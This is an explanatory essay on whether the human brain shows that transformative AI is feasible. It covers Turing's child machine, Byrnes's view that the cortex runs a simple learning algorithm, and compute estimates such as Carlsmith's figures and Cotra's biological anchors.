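# Brain-inspired algorithms as evidence for the feasibility of transformative AI

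## What the brain could tell us about building AI

The human brain weighs about 1.4 kilograms and can learn languages, trades and sciences. Some artificial intelligence (AI) researchers borrow ideas from it for their designs. Others treat it as evidence that engineers should eventually be able to build a generally intelligent machine, because the brain is a physical object that is already generally intelligent. People who agree about the brain's anatomy can still disagree about how much it demonstrates about building AI.

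### Terms

An algorithm is a finite list of exact steps that turns an input into an output, such as the method for long division taught in schools. A learning algorithm is a rule by which a system changes itself in response to experience, as distinct from what the system ends up knowing. A child in Osaka and a child in Lima presumably learn their first language by the same rule, though one learns Japanese and the other Spanish. A short rule can produce a great deal of intricate knowledge, so an adult brain may still have started from something simple.

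Researchers measure computation in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is an addition or multiplication of two numbers stored with a fixed number of digits, and FLOP/s is the number of these operations a machine performs each second. A machine that runs at 10^15 FLOP/s for a day performs about 9 × 10^19 FLOP.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can learn and do nearly any intellectual task a human can, but authors set the threshold differently. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks and colleagues, 2025) sets it at the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and scores systems from 0% to 100% on the kinds of tests that psychologists give to people. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the systems of 2025 fell short because this definition requires parity across the whole range of abilities, so wide knowledge could not make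 up for poor long-term memory. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes looks for more than test scores. His example of what existing AI cannot do is to write a business plan, found a company and grow it to a billion dollars a year in revenue without human help. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) argues that human cognition was never general, and that speed of adaptation to new tasks is a better measure.

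The term transformative AI refers to effects on the world. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, wrote for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and defined it as AI that brings about a transition at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. He added a more detailed definition, which any one of these would meet:

- AI that can do everything human scientists do, unaided, in developing a technology that drives such a transition;
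- AI that can do, unaided and at about human cost, the jobs that in 2016 made up most full-time employment or more than half of all wages;
- a technology that is itself AI, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, with an effect on that scale.

An AI could count as transformative while lacking many human abilities, for instance if it only sped up a few important sciences. Luke Muehlhauser writes in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"* that most people who read the short definition misunderstand it. Some authors set a higher bar. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) requires AI that can do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less, which it takes to mean under $25 an hour. Self-driving vehicles that took over every driving job in the world would not meet this standard.

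The brain's working parts are neurons, cells that signal to one another across junctions called synapses. The physicist Michael Nielsen gives rounded figures of 100 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections in *Is there a simple algorithm for intelligence?* (2015). Experience changes the strength of synapses, and neuroscientists think much of learning consists of such changes. The cortex, the brain's folded outer sheet, has about six layers and supports perception, language and planning. Below it, the brainstem joins the brain to the spinal cord and controls breathing, heartbeat and many reflexes, none of which a newborn has to learn. The genome, which parents pass on to their children, contains the instructions for growing the brain. It is a DNA sequence of about 3 billion base pairs, each of which takes one of four values and so holds two bits, for a total of about 6 billion bits, or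 750 megabytes.

### Possible, buildable, soon

People often run together three questions about human-level AI: whether physics allows it, whether people can build it, and when they will.

The brain is most directly relevant to whether physics allows transformative AI. Unless the brain relies on something non-physical, it is a physical object that already does what skeptics say no physical object can do. Nielsen thinks this is not in serious doubt, and expects people who deny it to look one day like the vitalists, who held that living things contain a special force beyond chemistry. He also grants that an intelligent computer may be extremely complicated and far beyond current technology.

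That concession marks the limit of an existence proof, a working example that shows something is possible but not how to make it. The Sun is an existence proof for fusion power, yet engineers have not built a commercial fusion plant after some seventy years of trying. Whether people can build human-level AI with the knowledge, hardware and time they will actually have is a question of feasibility, and inferring feasibility from the brain's existence requires further premises.

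Whether AGI is possible is a separate question from when it will arrive. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders think AGI is possible and likely to arrive someday, and have staked their careers on it, but they put the chance of their strict version by 2043 at 0.4%. They reached this figure by multiplying ten probabilities, each conditional on the earlier steps. Several of the ten concern robots, wars and regulation, so the figure is not an estimate of whether machines can think. Karnofsky, using a looser definition, gave transformative AI at least a 10% chance within twenty years of 2016. Much of the gap between the two estimates may be due to their forecasting different things.

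### The argument in four premises

Laid out in full, the argument from the brain to the feasibility of transformative AI runs as follows.

1. The brain is a physical system, and it produces general intelligence.
2. The part of the brain that matters for this is a simple learning algorithm.
3. People can find that algorithm.
4. The algorithm will run on hardware that people can afford.

Therefore people can build transformative AI.

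The conclusion requires one more small step, from general intelligence to large effects on the world. Few of these writers dispute it. Karnofsky judged that any AGI would probably meet his second condition, which concerns jobs and wages.

"Simple" in premise 2 is ambiguous. Nielsen leans toward a simple explanation of intelligence, but he does not believe anyone will ever write AI in a thousand lines of Python. He expects the key to consist of many powerful ideas, with a long way still to go. A simple algorithm could therefore mean one that fits on a few pages or, more loosely, one that a group of specialists could understand between them. The looser reading makes premise 2 easier to believe but premise 3 harder, since there is more to find.

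Byrnes accepts all four premises, and thinks the hardware in premise 4 could be a single gaming graphics card. Forecasters who use the brain only to estimate how many FLOP are needed don't rely on premises 2 and 3. They assume that researchers with that much computation will find some method that works, whether or not brains use it.

Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, rejected premise 2. As Nielsen recounts, Minsky attributed human intelligence to a large society of different processes, and if he was right, there is no single algorithm to find. Other skeptics don't dispute that the algorithm is simple but doubt premise 3, because knowing that it exists gives little idea of how long it will take to find. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders doubt premise 4 most. They estimate a 60% chance that suitable algorithms will be invented by 2043, but only a 16% chance, the lowest of their ten estimates,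 that running costs will fall below $25 an hour for the equivalent of one human worker.

If premise 2 is false, the brain is weaker evidence that people can build transformative AI, but they might still build it. Karnofsky saw many possible paths to transformative AI and stressed that some do not involve replicating most of what human brains do.

### Turing's child machine

The argument is about as old as AI research. The British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) gave an early version in the last section of *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the paper that proposed the imitation game, a test where a machine tries to pass for a person in written conversation. He asked what it would take to program a machine to play the game well, and started with hardware. Estimates of the brain's storage then ranged from 10^10 to 10^15 binary digits. Turing favored the low end, and thought most of that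 storage held visual impressions. He said he would be surprised if the game required more than 10^9 digits, at least against a blind opponent. That is half his estimate for the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. He was even less worried about speed, because parts of the machines of his day already worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells.

The remaining problem was programming. Turing produced about a thousand digits of program a day. At that pace, sixty people would need fifty years to write 10^9 digits if they threw nothing away, so he wanted a faster method.

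Turing proposed programming the mind of a child and then educating it. An adult mind, he reasoned, is the product of its state at birth, its education and its other experiences, so if the state at birth is simple, the teacher does most of the work instead of the programmer. He compared the child's brain to a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets." He hoped there was so little mechanism that something like it would be easy to program, and he assumed that educating the machine would take about as much work as educating a human child.

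This is an early form of premise 2, and Turing also had a plan for premise 3. In his plan, an experimenter builds a child machine, teaches it, sees how well it learns, then tries another. Turing compared this process to evolution, with the machine's structure as the hereditary material, changes to it as mutations, and the experimenter's judgment as natural selection. He expected the process to be faster than evolution, because an experimenter who can trace a weakness to its cause can probably think of a change that will fix it, whereas evolution depends on helpful mutations arising by chance.

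Turing also asked how learning could change a machine's rules if fixed rules completely describe how the machine will behave. He answered that learning changes only lesser rules, which are valid temporarily, and he suggested a parallel with the Constitution of the United States. The learning algorithm stays fixed, like a constitution, while what the machine has learned can change, like the ordinary laws made under it. He also concluded that the teacher of such a machine would often know very little about what was going on inside it.

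Turing noted that reward and punishment could do only part of the teaching. A teacher with no other way to communicate can convey no more information than the number of rewards and punishments given, so the pupil also needs some kind of language.

Turing admitted that he had no very convincing positive arguments that any of this would work. He had built one child machine and taught it a few things, but his teaching method was too unorthodox for him to call the experiment a success. He also left open whether the child machine should be as simple as possible or should start with a complete system of logical inference built in. His hardware estimates are the easiest part to check. The 10^9 binary digits of storage he estimated equal 125 megabytes, and a cheap phone now holds hundreds of times that. Unless his figure was far too low, a lack of storage is not what has delayed the child machine.

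### Where AI stands in late 2026

Today's leading AI systems are large language models, neural networks that learn mainly by predicting text. They learn, as Turing proposed, but nobody built them by copying the brain. They are brain-inspired in the limited sense that they use a loose idea from neuroscience, simple units joined by adjustable connections. Anthropic trained its model Claude Fable 5 on material from the public internet, other datasets and the output of other models, then trained it further to behave as an assistant (Anthropic 2026). None of this requires a theory of how the cortex works. Its successor, Claude Fable 5.2, ranked first on the index of the independent tester Artificial Analysis, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. Anthropic's page *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that in the company's own tests the model can run ambiguous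 engineering work for days and coordinate more than a thousand subordinate agents. On November 20, 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof, developed with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers open since 1859. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two expert groups certified the computer-checked version the next day. Models are weaker where success is hard to check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when the evaluation group METR had models design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful. At OpenAI, agents working alone completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) still describes humans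 as central to AI development, so these systems fall short of Karnofsky's standard of doing all of a scientist's work unaided.

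## The view that the brain runs a simple algorithm people can find

Turing hoped that a child's brain contained little mechanism, and Steven Byrnes believes something similar about the cortex. In *Foom & Doom 1*, published in June 2025 and expanded in July 2026, he proposes that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that large language models lack, and that researchers will eventually find it by working out how the cortex learns. He would prefer that they not find it, at least until someone knows how to make the resulting machine safe.

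### One design that learned everything

Byrnes starts with the anatomy of the human cortex, which consists of about 100 million repeating units. Each unit has roughly six layers, each with its own neuron types and connection pattern. Byrnes thinks the units all run more or less the same learning algorithm from random starting settings, and that a patch of cortex ends up handling vision or language because of the signals that reach it. If so, an engineer who wanted to copy the cortex would not have to work out a separate method for each unit. Neuroscientists disagree about how uniform the cortex is.

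Byrnes argues that eight billion people carry copies of basically one brain design, and that without any redesign, they and their forebears invented farming, science, computers and rocket ships, none of which has a straightforward connection to life on the African savannah. Similarly, an ordinary person can sit down at the controls of a new remote-controlled robot and improve within hours, without anyone having to breed a new kind of human or fund a research program. He expects the same of real AGI. He thinks one AI design will learn each industry on the job, so nobody will need to adapt it. Economists, by contrast, tend to assume that people will have to adapt AI to each new industry, and many AI researchers assume that AI will eventually take over the adapting.

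Byrnes also points out that the brain's design has to fit into a small genome, but in the comments under the post he ranks that argument below one about rockets. People can learn rocket engineering even though none of their distant ancestors did anything like it, so natural selection can't have given the brain special tricks for it. People must learn it by relying on regularities that rockets share with almost everything else: patterns tend to recur, things often consist of other things, and patterns tend to be local in time and space. Byrnes can't see how an algorithm that assumes nothing more specific than this could be impossibly intricate. He makes the same case with quantum mechanics in *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 2. “Learning from scratch” in the brain*. He anticipates the reply that making tools or tracking animals was already a bit like rocket engineering, and he accepts it,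 because tracking and rocketry share those same broad regularities.

The last step of the argument is the weak one. The argument gives good reason to think that the algorithm contains little that is specific to any one subject, but a general-purpose algorithm need not be small. A modern compiler, the software that translates a programmer's code into machine instructions, can handle programs for purposes its developers never imagined, yet the leading compilers run to millions of lines. Byrnes could reply that much of that code exists to make the results faster, and that a student can write a bare compiler in a semester. He suggests that some of the brain's complexity likewise only speeds up learning a bit. But a compiler that runs a thousand times slower still compiles, whereas a child who learned a thousand times more slowly would never learn to talk. The rocket argument is therefore stronger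 against the idea that intelligence is a collection of subject-specific tricks than against the idea that it is a general algorithm with many intricate parts. Byrnes himself puts the most weight on the uniformity of the cortex, ahead of both rockets and genome size.

### What can stay complicated

Byrnes doesn't think the whole brain is simple. Something in it specifies exactly which muscles to contract in order to vomit, and nobody needs to copy that to build AGI. He doesn't expect anyone to understand the brain's whole algorithm until after superintelligence exists.

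In *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain*, Byrnes separates what a circuit usefully does from how its neurons do it. Neuroscientists have spent decades studying a cluster of about thirty neurons in crustaceans, and they still can't completely explain how it works, even with its full wiring diagram. Yet its output is just a steady rhythm, which a programmer can generate with a single line of Python. Byrnes expects the cortex to be similar, with horribly complicated details but a function that people can understand and rewrite. He even expects the main principles of human intelligence to be easier to work out than the nervous system of a 100-neuron worm. People know what intelligence is supposed to achieve, whereas any quirk of the worm could be an accident or an adaptation to an event that happens once every five generations.

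He grants that the large-scale wiring of the cortex may be fairly complicated too, and cites a study that distinguishes 180 areas. But he thinks researchers could copy such details from the neuroscience literature, and that some of them are optional. Infants sometimes recover fully from brain damage, and people have lived independently and held jobs without a cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that normally contains more than half of its neurons.

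He also doesn't think that anyone knows the algorithm now. Dozens of theories try to explain what the six layers of the cortex do, but they contradict one another, and the simulations that support some of them are toy models. He reasons that a programmer could run a correct and complete theory, and that the resulting program would see, talk and found companies. Since no such program exists, he concludes that important ideas about learning are still missing. Someone who doubts that the algorithm is simple would also expect this record of failure.

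### Hawkins, Ng and Cannell

Byrnes credits part of his picture to Jeff Hawkins, who designed the PalmPilot handheld computer before turning to neuroscience. Hawkins's 2004 book *On Intelligence* argued to a wide audience that the cortex runs a single learning algorithm, citing as partial support an experiment in which ferrets came to see with a part of the cortex that normally handles sound. Andrew Ng, who helped found the Google Brain research team, taught the idea to machine-learning students as the "one learning algorithm" hypothesis. In his later book *A Thousand Brains*, Hawkins says the cortex learns models but has no goals of its own. As Byrnes paraphrases the argument, a cortex by itself would do nothing, like a map lying on a table, so copying it would be safe. Byrnes replies that nobody planned to build a cortex alone, and that the safety of an AGI depends on the cortex together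 with whatever gives it goals.

Jacob Cannell (2015), in *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine*, stated the view more formally. His universal learning machine has three inborn parts: a starting bias toward some models of the world over others, an initial set of rewards, and a learning procedure that keeps rewriting the machine's internal programs to earn more reward. He expected the starting bias to be tiny compared with what the machine later learns. The machine becomes a visual system if it is trained on images and a speech recognizer if it is trained on speech. He attributed 99.999% of the information in an adult mind to culture.

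Cannell and Byrnes agree about the brain but draw different lessons for engineers. Cannell concluded from the deep learning of 2015 that people already had roughly the right sort of algorithm, because simple training rules on fast graphics chips had overtaken hand-built systems in vision and speech. He therefore expected AGI at around the time when artificial networks matched the brain in computing power. Byrnes thinks that people still lack the right algorithm and that more hardware won't supply it. Cannell also cites research in which many different learning algorithms, given suitable sensory data, developed features like those of the cortex. He counts this as evidence for one learning algorithm, but it could equally mean that the exact algorithm matters little and engineers don't need to find a particular one.

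### The learner and its rewards

A learning algorithm needs training signals that determine what it learns. To account for them, Byrnes divides the brain into two subsystems in *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 3. Two subsystems*. The learning subsystem makes up more than 90% of the brain's volume and includes the cortex and the cerebellum. Its outputs are useless to the animal at first and improve only with experience. The steering subsystem is mainly the brainstem and the hypothalamus, a small region deep in the brain that regulates hunger, temperature and hormones. It works from birth because its rules come from the genome. It runs reflexes and sends rewards and other training signals to the learning subsystem. Human and squirrel cortexes may use much the same algorithm, but a squirrel's brainstem might reward burying nuts in the fall while a human's rewards social status.

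The two halves even need separate sensory systems. Mice flee when a dark shape expands overhead, which may be a bird. Evolution could not have attached this reflex to the visual cortex, because a cortex that learns from scratch has no fixed set of neurons that will represent expanding dark shapes. So the mouse has a second, cruder visual system in its brainstem, with the detector and the escape response already connected.

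An AGI would also need a steering system, but Byrnes thinks a small one might be enough. He lists curiosity, an attraction to human language and activity, and some signals that help set up the learner's architecture as plausible essentials. Curiosity matters most early on, before the system has learned that information is useful. Without the attraction to people, the system might study something like the shapes of clouds indefinitely. Byrnes thinks it could do without hunger, disgust and the social instincts. His evidence is that high-functioning sociopaths, autistic people and people with schizophrenia are all generally intelligent even though their social drives differ greatly. He guesses that a competent researcher might get the essentials right in a couple of tries, but adds that it might turn out to be very hard.

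The neuroscientist Adam Marblestone discusses this two-part picture in the magazine *Asterisk*, but he thinks the main thing engineers lack is the brain's training signals, while Byrnes thinks it is the cortex's learning algorithm. Marblestone divides AI research into architectures, learning rules and training signals, and thinks researchers have substantially mastered the first two. Since 2016 he has argued that evolution built many specialized training signals into the brain, each teaching some part of the cortex what the animal needs to know.

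His example of how elaborate the rewards may be is the shame a scientist feels after making a mistake in front of an admired colleague. The steering system contains no concept of a scientist or of admiration, so something has to connect the learned concept to the inborn reaction. Byrnes proposes that circuits called Thought Assessors do this, and Marblestone explains and largely endorses the idea. Each circuit receives activity from the learning system and learns to predict one particular steering signal, such as laughter or flight, by keeping the inputs that improve its predictions and weakening the rest. With enough practice, an abstract thought can then trigger an inborn reaction. There may be hundreds or thousands of these circuits. Marblestone notes that even a fruit fly has about twenty kinds of dopamine neuron, which deliver different training signals to different compartments of its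 learning center.

Counts of cell types fit this view. In *Asterisk* he cites a 2023 atlas of the mouse brain in which a disproportionate share of the distinct cell types were in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (2026) reviews several such atlases and similarly concludes that the cortex grows by repeating modules, while the steering system has many specialized parts. However, cell types are a rough guide to what intelligence requires, because the regions in the steering system also control breathing, body temperature and salt appetite, which an AGI could do without.

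If Marblestone is right, the missing part may be harder to find than Byrnes hopes. The rocket argument does not apply here, because rewards are the part of the brain that evolution did have time to fit to particular tasks. Byrnes is also much less sure that people can extract the useful function of a circuit in the brainstem or hypothalamus. An instinct there might have helped ancestral humans in 500 situations and hurt them in 499 others, so it would have no clear purpose for an engineer to rediscover. Marblestone thinks testing the theory properly would take brain-mapping megaprojects and more than a few years.

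Engineers don't have to use evolution's rewards. They can write their own, as they do for programs that play games, and Marblestone himself says only that a brain-like AGI would need "at least a simple steering subsystem." His main interest is in how evolved rewards make people care about one another, which is a safety question. Byrnes's evidence that a short list of drives would be enough is weaker than it looks, because a sociopath still has nearly all of the ordinary human drives. Such cases show that people can be intelligent without typical social instincts, but not that a learner with little besides curiosity and an interest in speech would grow up to do science. Nobody has built such a learner to test this. The extra difficulty probably matters mostly to people who want a machine with human motives, and less to people who only want a capable one.

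### From a simple algorithm to one graphics card

Byrnes guesses from his picture of the brain that human-level AGI will need roughly one consumer gaming graphics card for both training and running. His reasoning is in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), which makes a narrower claim. He gives a 75% chance that a top gaming PC of January 2023 could *run* an AGI as able as the mathematician John von Neumann at human speed, but only after the method had been widely known for about three years and people had spent that time working on its efficiency.

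Byrnes estimates the brain's computation by taking 10^13 to 10^14 signals across synapses per second and allowing one FLOP for each, which gives at most 10^14 FLOP/s. Nvidia's RTX 4090, the graphics card he has in mind, can do 8.3 × 10^13 FLOP/s. He considers the brain figure a very conservative upper bound, because a programmer who understands an algorithm can write it directly instead of simulating neurons. For example, one programmer tried to emulate a Super Nintendo perfectly and struggled to run the result on a computer with a thousand times the console's clock speed, but less exact emulators had run the same games on ordinary PCs in the 1990s. Byrnes thinks writing the brain's algorithm directly could reduce the computation by a factor of 100, though he says he gives no justification for this number.

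The simplicity of the brain's algorithm supports only part of this estimate. A short program can require an enormous amount of computation. Checking every possible continuation of a chess game takes a few lines of code, but no computer will ever finish the job. Byrnes bases his number on the brain's level of activity, and someone who thought the brain's algorithm was messy could start from the same level. Simplicity adds a reason to think that programmers can match the brain's efficiency. If that efficiency depended on millions of years of fine-tuning, they might need far more computation than the brain does. Byrnes's own main doubt is that researchers might miss some principle the brain uses to save computation, make up for it with brute force, and still not have found it years later.

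Cannell accepts the simple algorithm but disagrees with Byrnes about the hardware. He thinks training an AGI would take about 1,000 graphics cards, mainly because each card has too little memory. Byrnes had estimated that an adult brain stores at most about 10 gigabytes of information. He later raised that limit to 100 gigabytes after a reader reminded him of people like Kim Peek, who reportedly memorized thousands of books. If the true figure is near the new limit, it won't fit in the 16 gigabytes of memory Byrnes had assumed, but he kept his headline probabilities. Graphics cards also reach their rated speed only on dense blocks of arithmetic, whereas signals in the brain are sparse.

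Bringing up a child to be a 20-year-old engineer takes about twenty times as much brain activity as one year of the engineer's work. Byrnes assumes the same ratio holds for machines, so training would take twenty years on one card. Karnofsky, apparently extrapolating from language models, put the ratio at several hundred million. Byrnes has no good explanation for the gap beyond saying that different algorithms are different. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he also expects training runs to last a couple of weeks. If training takes twenty years on one card, finishing that quickly would require about 500 cards working in parallel, or an algorithm several hundred times more efficient than the brain. Five hundred cards is still very few by the standards of AI companies, so his warning that thousands of groups could afford AGI still holds. But training on a single card in a basement would require either a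 wait of about twenty years or efficiency gains that he hasn't demonstrated.

### From a first impressive system to superintelligence

Byrnes's boldest inference is that it might take 0 to 30 person-years of research to get from the first impressive system of the new kind to superintelligence. He defines superintelligence as AI that figures things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field. The *AI 2027* scenario, a forecast built around language models, has millions of person-years going into the same stretch. Byrnes thinks this stretch would last two years at most, and perhaps no time at all if a single training run reaches both milestones. His estimate excludes the work of building the first impressive system, which he expects to be most of the labor.

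Byrnes gives the simple core as his main reason, but it isn't enough to support the estimate on its own. A second reason is that language models get useful quickly by copying what people have written, whereas a brain-like system would have to work things out for itself, as deaf children in Nicaragua did when they created a grammatical sign language that nobody had taught them. Byrnes therefore expects such a system to look useless for a long time. He argues that anything that could hold it back from superintelligence would already have held it back from doing useful intellectual work. He compares it to AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. Getting a program like that to the level of a skilled human took a lot of work, but getting it far beyond that level took very little more.

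AlphaZero had advantages that a scientist lacks. It was given the exact rules of its games and could play millions of them quickly, with a clear result each time. A machine that studies cancer or runs a company has to wait for results, which are often ambiguous. Byrnes could accept all this and say that humans manage anyway. Even so, the claim that progress won't stall at around the human level is an assumption about feedback and experience, and it doesn't follow from the algorithm being short.

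Byrnes also lists ways to improve on a human brain once someone has copied its algorithm: more neurons, higher speed, stronger curiosity, and copies that share what they learn. The AI researcher Paul Christiano has argued in general terms that developers would use such advantages early, to make up for an algorithm that was still poor, so progress would be gradual. Byrnes answers that gradual progress requires a bottleneck that is slow to remove, and he can't think of one. If researchers get stuck, he adds, they can turn to about 100,000 neuroscience papers, which will make sense once the main idea is clear. That hope is reasonable, but his inability to think of a bottleneck is weak evidence that none will appear in a kind of system nobody has built.

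The nearest precedent, backpropagation, is evidence against the estimate of 30 person-years. Researchers had this simple rule, which trains most neural networks, in the 1980s, but for years it worked only on small problems. After networks trained with it became impressive in the early 2010s, people spent far more than 30 person-years improving them. In his July 2026 addition, Byrnes replies that the long run of improvements to language models is partly a misleading story, and that the real part comes from those models' dependence on huge amounts of data and computation, which a brain-like system would not share. His reply assumes that training will take little computation, so if the graphics-card estimate is badly wrong, the estimate of 30 person-years also loses much of its support.

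## The view that the brain's computing power is what matters

Forecasters who don't believe in a simple algorithm can still use the brain to estimate how much computation general intelligence takes, and expect ordinary machine learning to produce it once that much computation is cheap. This approach appeals to them because the price of computation has fallen steadily enough to extrapolate, while they have no way to plot progress toward an unknown algorithm.

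### From the retina to the whole brain

The roboticist Hans Moravec made a well-known forecast of this kind in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. He estimated how much computation a program would need to do the work of the retina, the nerve tissue that first processes what the eye sees, and scaled that up to 10^13 operations per second for the whole brain. He expected supercomputers to reach that speed, and AI to reach human level, by about 2010. Supercomputers did reach it by then, but without human-level AI. The inventor Ray Kurzweil later put the brain at 2 × 10^16 operations per second and expected a $1,000 computer to match it in 2023. Even the RTX 4090, the graphics card in Byrnes's estimate, does less than a hundredth of that. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky recounts both forecasts in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) as examples of what he calls a trick that never works.

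Moravec and Kurzweil knew that a fast computer is useless without the right software. Machine learning makes part of the software problem a hardware problem again, because training uses computation and data to produce software that nobody knows how to write by hand. But training a model takes far more computation than running it. One image classifier needs about 10^10 FLOP to label a picture, but its developers used about 10^19 FLOP, a billion times more, to train it. Joseph Carlsmith gives this example in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), a report he wrote for Open Philanthropy after consulting more than thirty experts.

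Carlsmith estimated how much computation would be enough to match a brain, not the least that could. He compares this to planning a brick bridge by studying an old steel one. A builder can work out that 100,000 bricks would do the steel's job without learning whether 20,000 would. Carlsmith used four methods, and he trusts the one based on the brain's mechanisms most. The brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, and he thinks a neuron fires between once every ten seconds and once a second on average, so about 10^13 to 10^15 signals cross synapses each second. Allowing 1 to 100 FLOP for each signal gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. Modeling when each of the 10^11 neurons fires adds a similar amount. He guesses that learning fits within the range too, and that the brain's other chemical and electrical signals add little because most are slower, rarer or less precise.

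Carlsmith's second method follows Moravec in scaling up from a part of the brain whose work a machine can already do. He gets 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP/s by starting from neural networks that imitate the retina, and 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s by starting from image classifiers and the visual cortex, though he calls the inputs to the second estimate "very made-up." The third method relies on a physical law that sets the minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information. Under that law, an ideal computer running on the brain's 20 watts could do at most about 7 × 10^21 ordinary FLOP/s. Matching the brain could take more than this, since the brain may not work through anything like ordinary FLOP. The fourth method, which Carlsmith only sketches, compares how fast brains and computers move information.

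In his 2020 report "How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?", Joseph Carlsmith concludes that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the brain, given the right software. He puts the chance that it takes more than 10^21 FLOP/s below 10%. In 2020 a $10,000 chip could do about 10^14 FLOP/s, so if 10^15 is enough, a small company could already afford the hardware to run a human-level mind. He warns that this doesn't mean such a mind is coming soon, because someone still has to create it.

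### Cotra's biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra, Carlsmith's colleague at Open Philanthropy, used his estimate in a 2020 draft report that tried to estimate when transformative AI would arrive. She estimated how much computation it would take to train such a system with the algorithms of 2020. Then she forecast how fast computation would get cheaper, how much more developers would spend on it, and how quickly better algorithms would reduce the amount needed. The forecast date is the year when the available computation exceeds the amount required.

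Nobody knew how much computation was required, so Cotra took several guesses from biology, called them anchors and weighted them by plausibility. The lifetime anchor is the computation a brain performs from birth to adulthood. The evolution anchor is the computation performed by all the nervous systems in the history of animal life, more than 10^40 FLOP. The genome anchor assumes a network with about as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes. The remaining anchors assume an artificial network that uses about as much computation as a brain and learns by the usual methods of machine learning. The computation needed to train it depends heavily on the horizon, meaning how long the system has to act before it gets feedback on how well it did. If feedback takes a year instead of a second, each lesson takes about 30 million times as much computation.

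Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, explains that Cotra gave the anchors a combined weight of 90% and kept 10% for the possibility that all of them are far too low. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), Cotra recalls that the model gave about a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2036 and a 50% chance by about 2050.

### Thirty years at 10^15 FLOP/s

The lifetime anchor is the simplest of these and the closest to the argument from the brain's example. A brain running at 10^15 FLOP/s performs about 10^24 FLOP in thirty years (about 10^9 seconds). According to Byrnes's *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”* (2021), Cotra estimated that this much computation would cost about $10 million in 2019. DeepMind had already used about 10^23 FLOP to train AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft II.

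Cotra then multiplied the estimate by about 1,000 because she expected human engineering to be less efficient than biology. This moved its center to 10^27 FLOP. One of her reasons was that many AI models already needed far more data than a person takes in over a lifetime. Another was that human inventions typically use 10 to 1,000 times more energy to run than their natural counterparts, and 1,000 to 100,000 times more to make.

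Even with the extra factor, she gave this anchor a weight of only 5%. She reasoned that to become transformative with so little training, an ordinary neural network would probably have to run on a thousandth of the brain's computation or less and learn from tasks that give feedback within about ten seconds. She thought the first condition quite unlikely, since it would make the network much more efficient than the brain. She doubted the second because the abilities that matter most may take a long time to show results. She also argued that if the anchor were right, there was a large chance that $30 million to $1 billion would already have bought transformative AI. Many companies could have afforded that, but none had built it.

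Byrnes answers that people can't run an algorithm that nobody has invented. If human intelligence depends on an undiscovered learning algorithm, people can learn little about its cost from what companies achieved with other algorithms, or about how it would scale from how ordinary networks scale. This is a fair defense of the anchor as an estimate of cost, but it makes the anchor useless for predicting a date, because the date now depends on when someone finds the algorithm. Byrnes forecasts only what happens after that. He thinks it plausible, meaning a chance above 25%, that within ten years of the discovery developers would have polished systems that could train transformative AI for under $10 million. Deep learning took about seven years to go from its breakthrough in image recognition in 2012 to the language model GPT-2, and he expects much of the equipment and expertise to carry over.

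Byrnes also argues that the factor of 1,000 counts the same inefficiency twice, because Carlsmith had already converted neurons and synapses into FLOP and Cotra had priced those FLOP at the cost of real hardware. On hardware that does 5 × 10^9 FLOP per joule, a machine matching Carlsmith's estimate would draw 200 kilowatts, 10,000 times as much as a brain. Byrnes says it would make no sense to multiply that by another 1,000, to 200 megawatts, just because machines generally waste more energy than animals do. He thinks the right factor is well below 1 once programmers have had a few years to improve efficiency, because, as in his graphics-card estimate, they would write the algorithm directly instead of simulating neurons.

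For a machine that learns the way a brain does, the double-counting objection seems right. Given similar experience, it should learn about as much as a person would, so the factor has no extra training computation to cover. But an ordinary neural network may need a thousand times more experience than a child to learn the same thing, and Carlsmith's figure for running a brain doesn't include that. So Cotra and Byrnes are estimating the computing power needed for different machines. In either case, the comparisons between artifacts and their natural counterparts are a poor basis for the factor. In *Open Thread 422* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander passes on an observation from a reader, David Schneider-Joseph, that they included dialysis machines against kidneys and solar panels against leaves. Comparisons like these would have given almost the same answer twenty years earlier or later,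 however good the learning algorithms of the time were.

### Birds and planes

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later worked on the *AI 2027* scenario, argues in *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* (2021) that the brain's complexity and our poor understanding of it are almost no evidence either way about how long AI will take, though many people who expect it to take a long time point to them. He imagines someone in the late 1800s making the same case against flying machines. This skeptic points out that birds flap their wings, while the proposed machines had fixed wings and propellers. The skeptic adds that birds might depend on the way air seeps between their feathers, and that nobody knew how buzzards could soar from one horizon to the other without flapping. Much of this was true, but people still built airplanes, which don't need to do most of what birds do.

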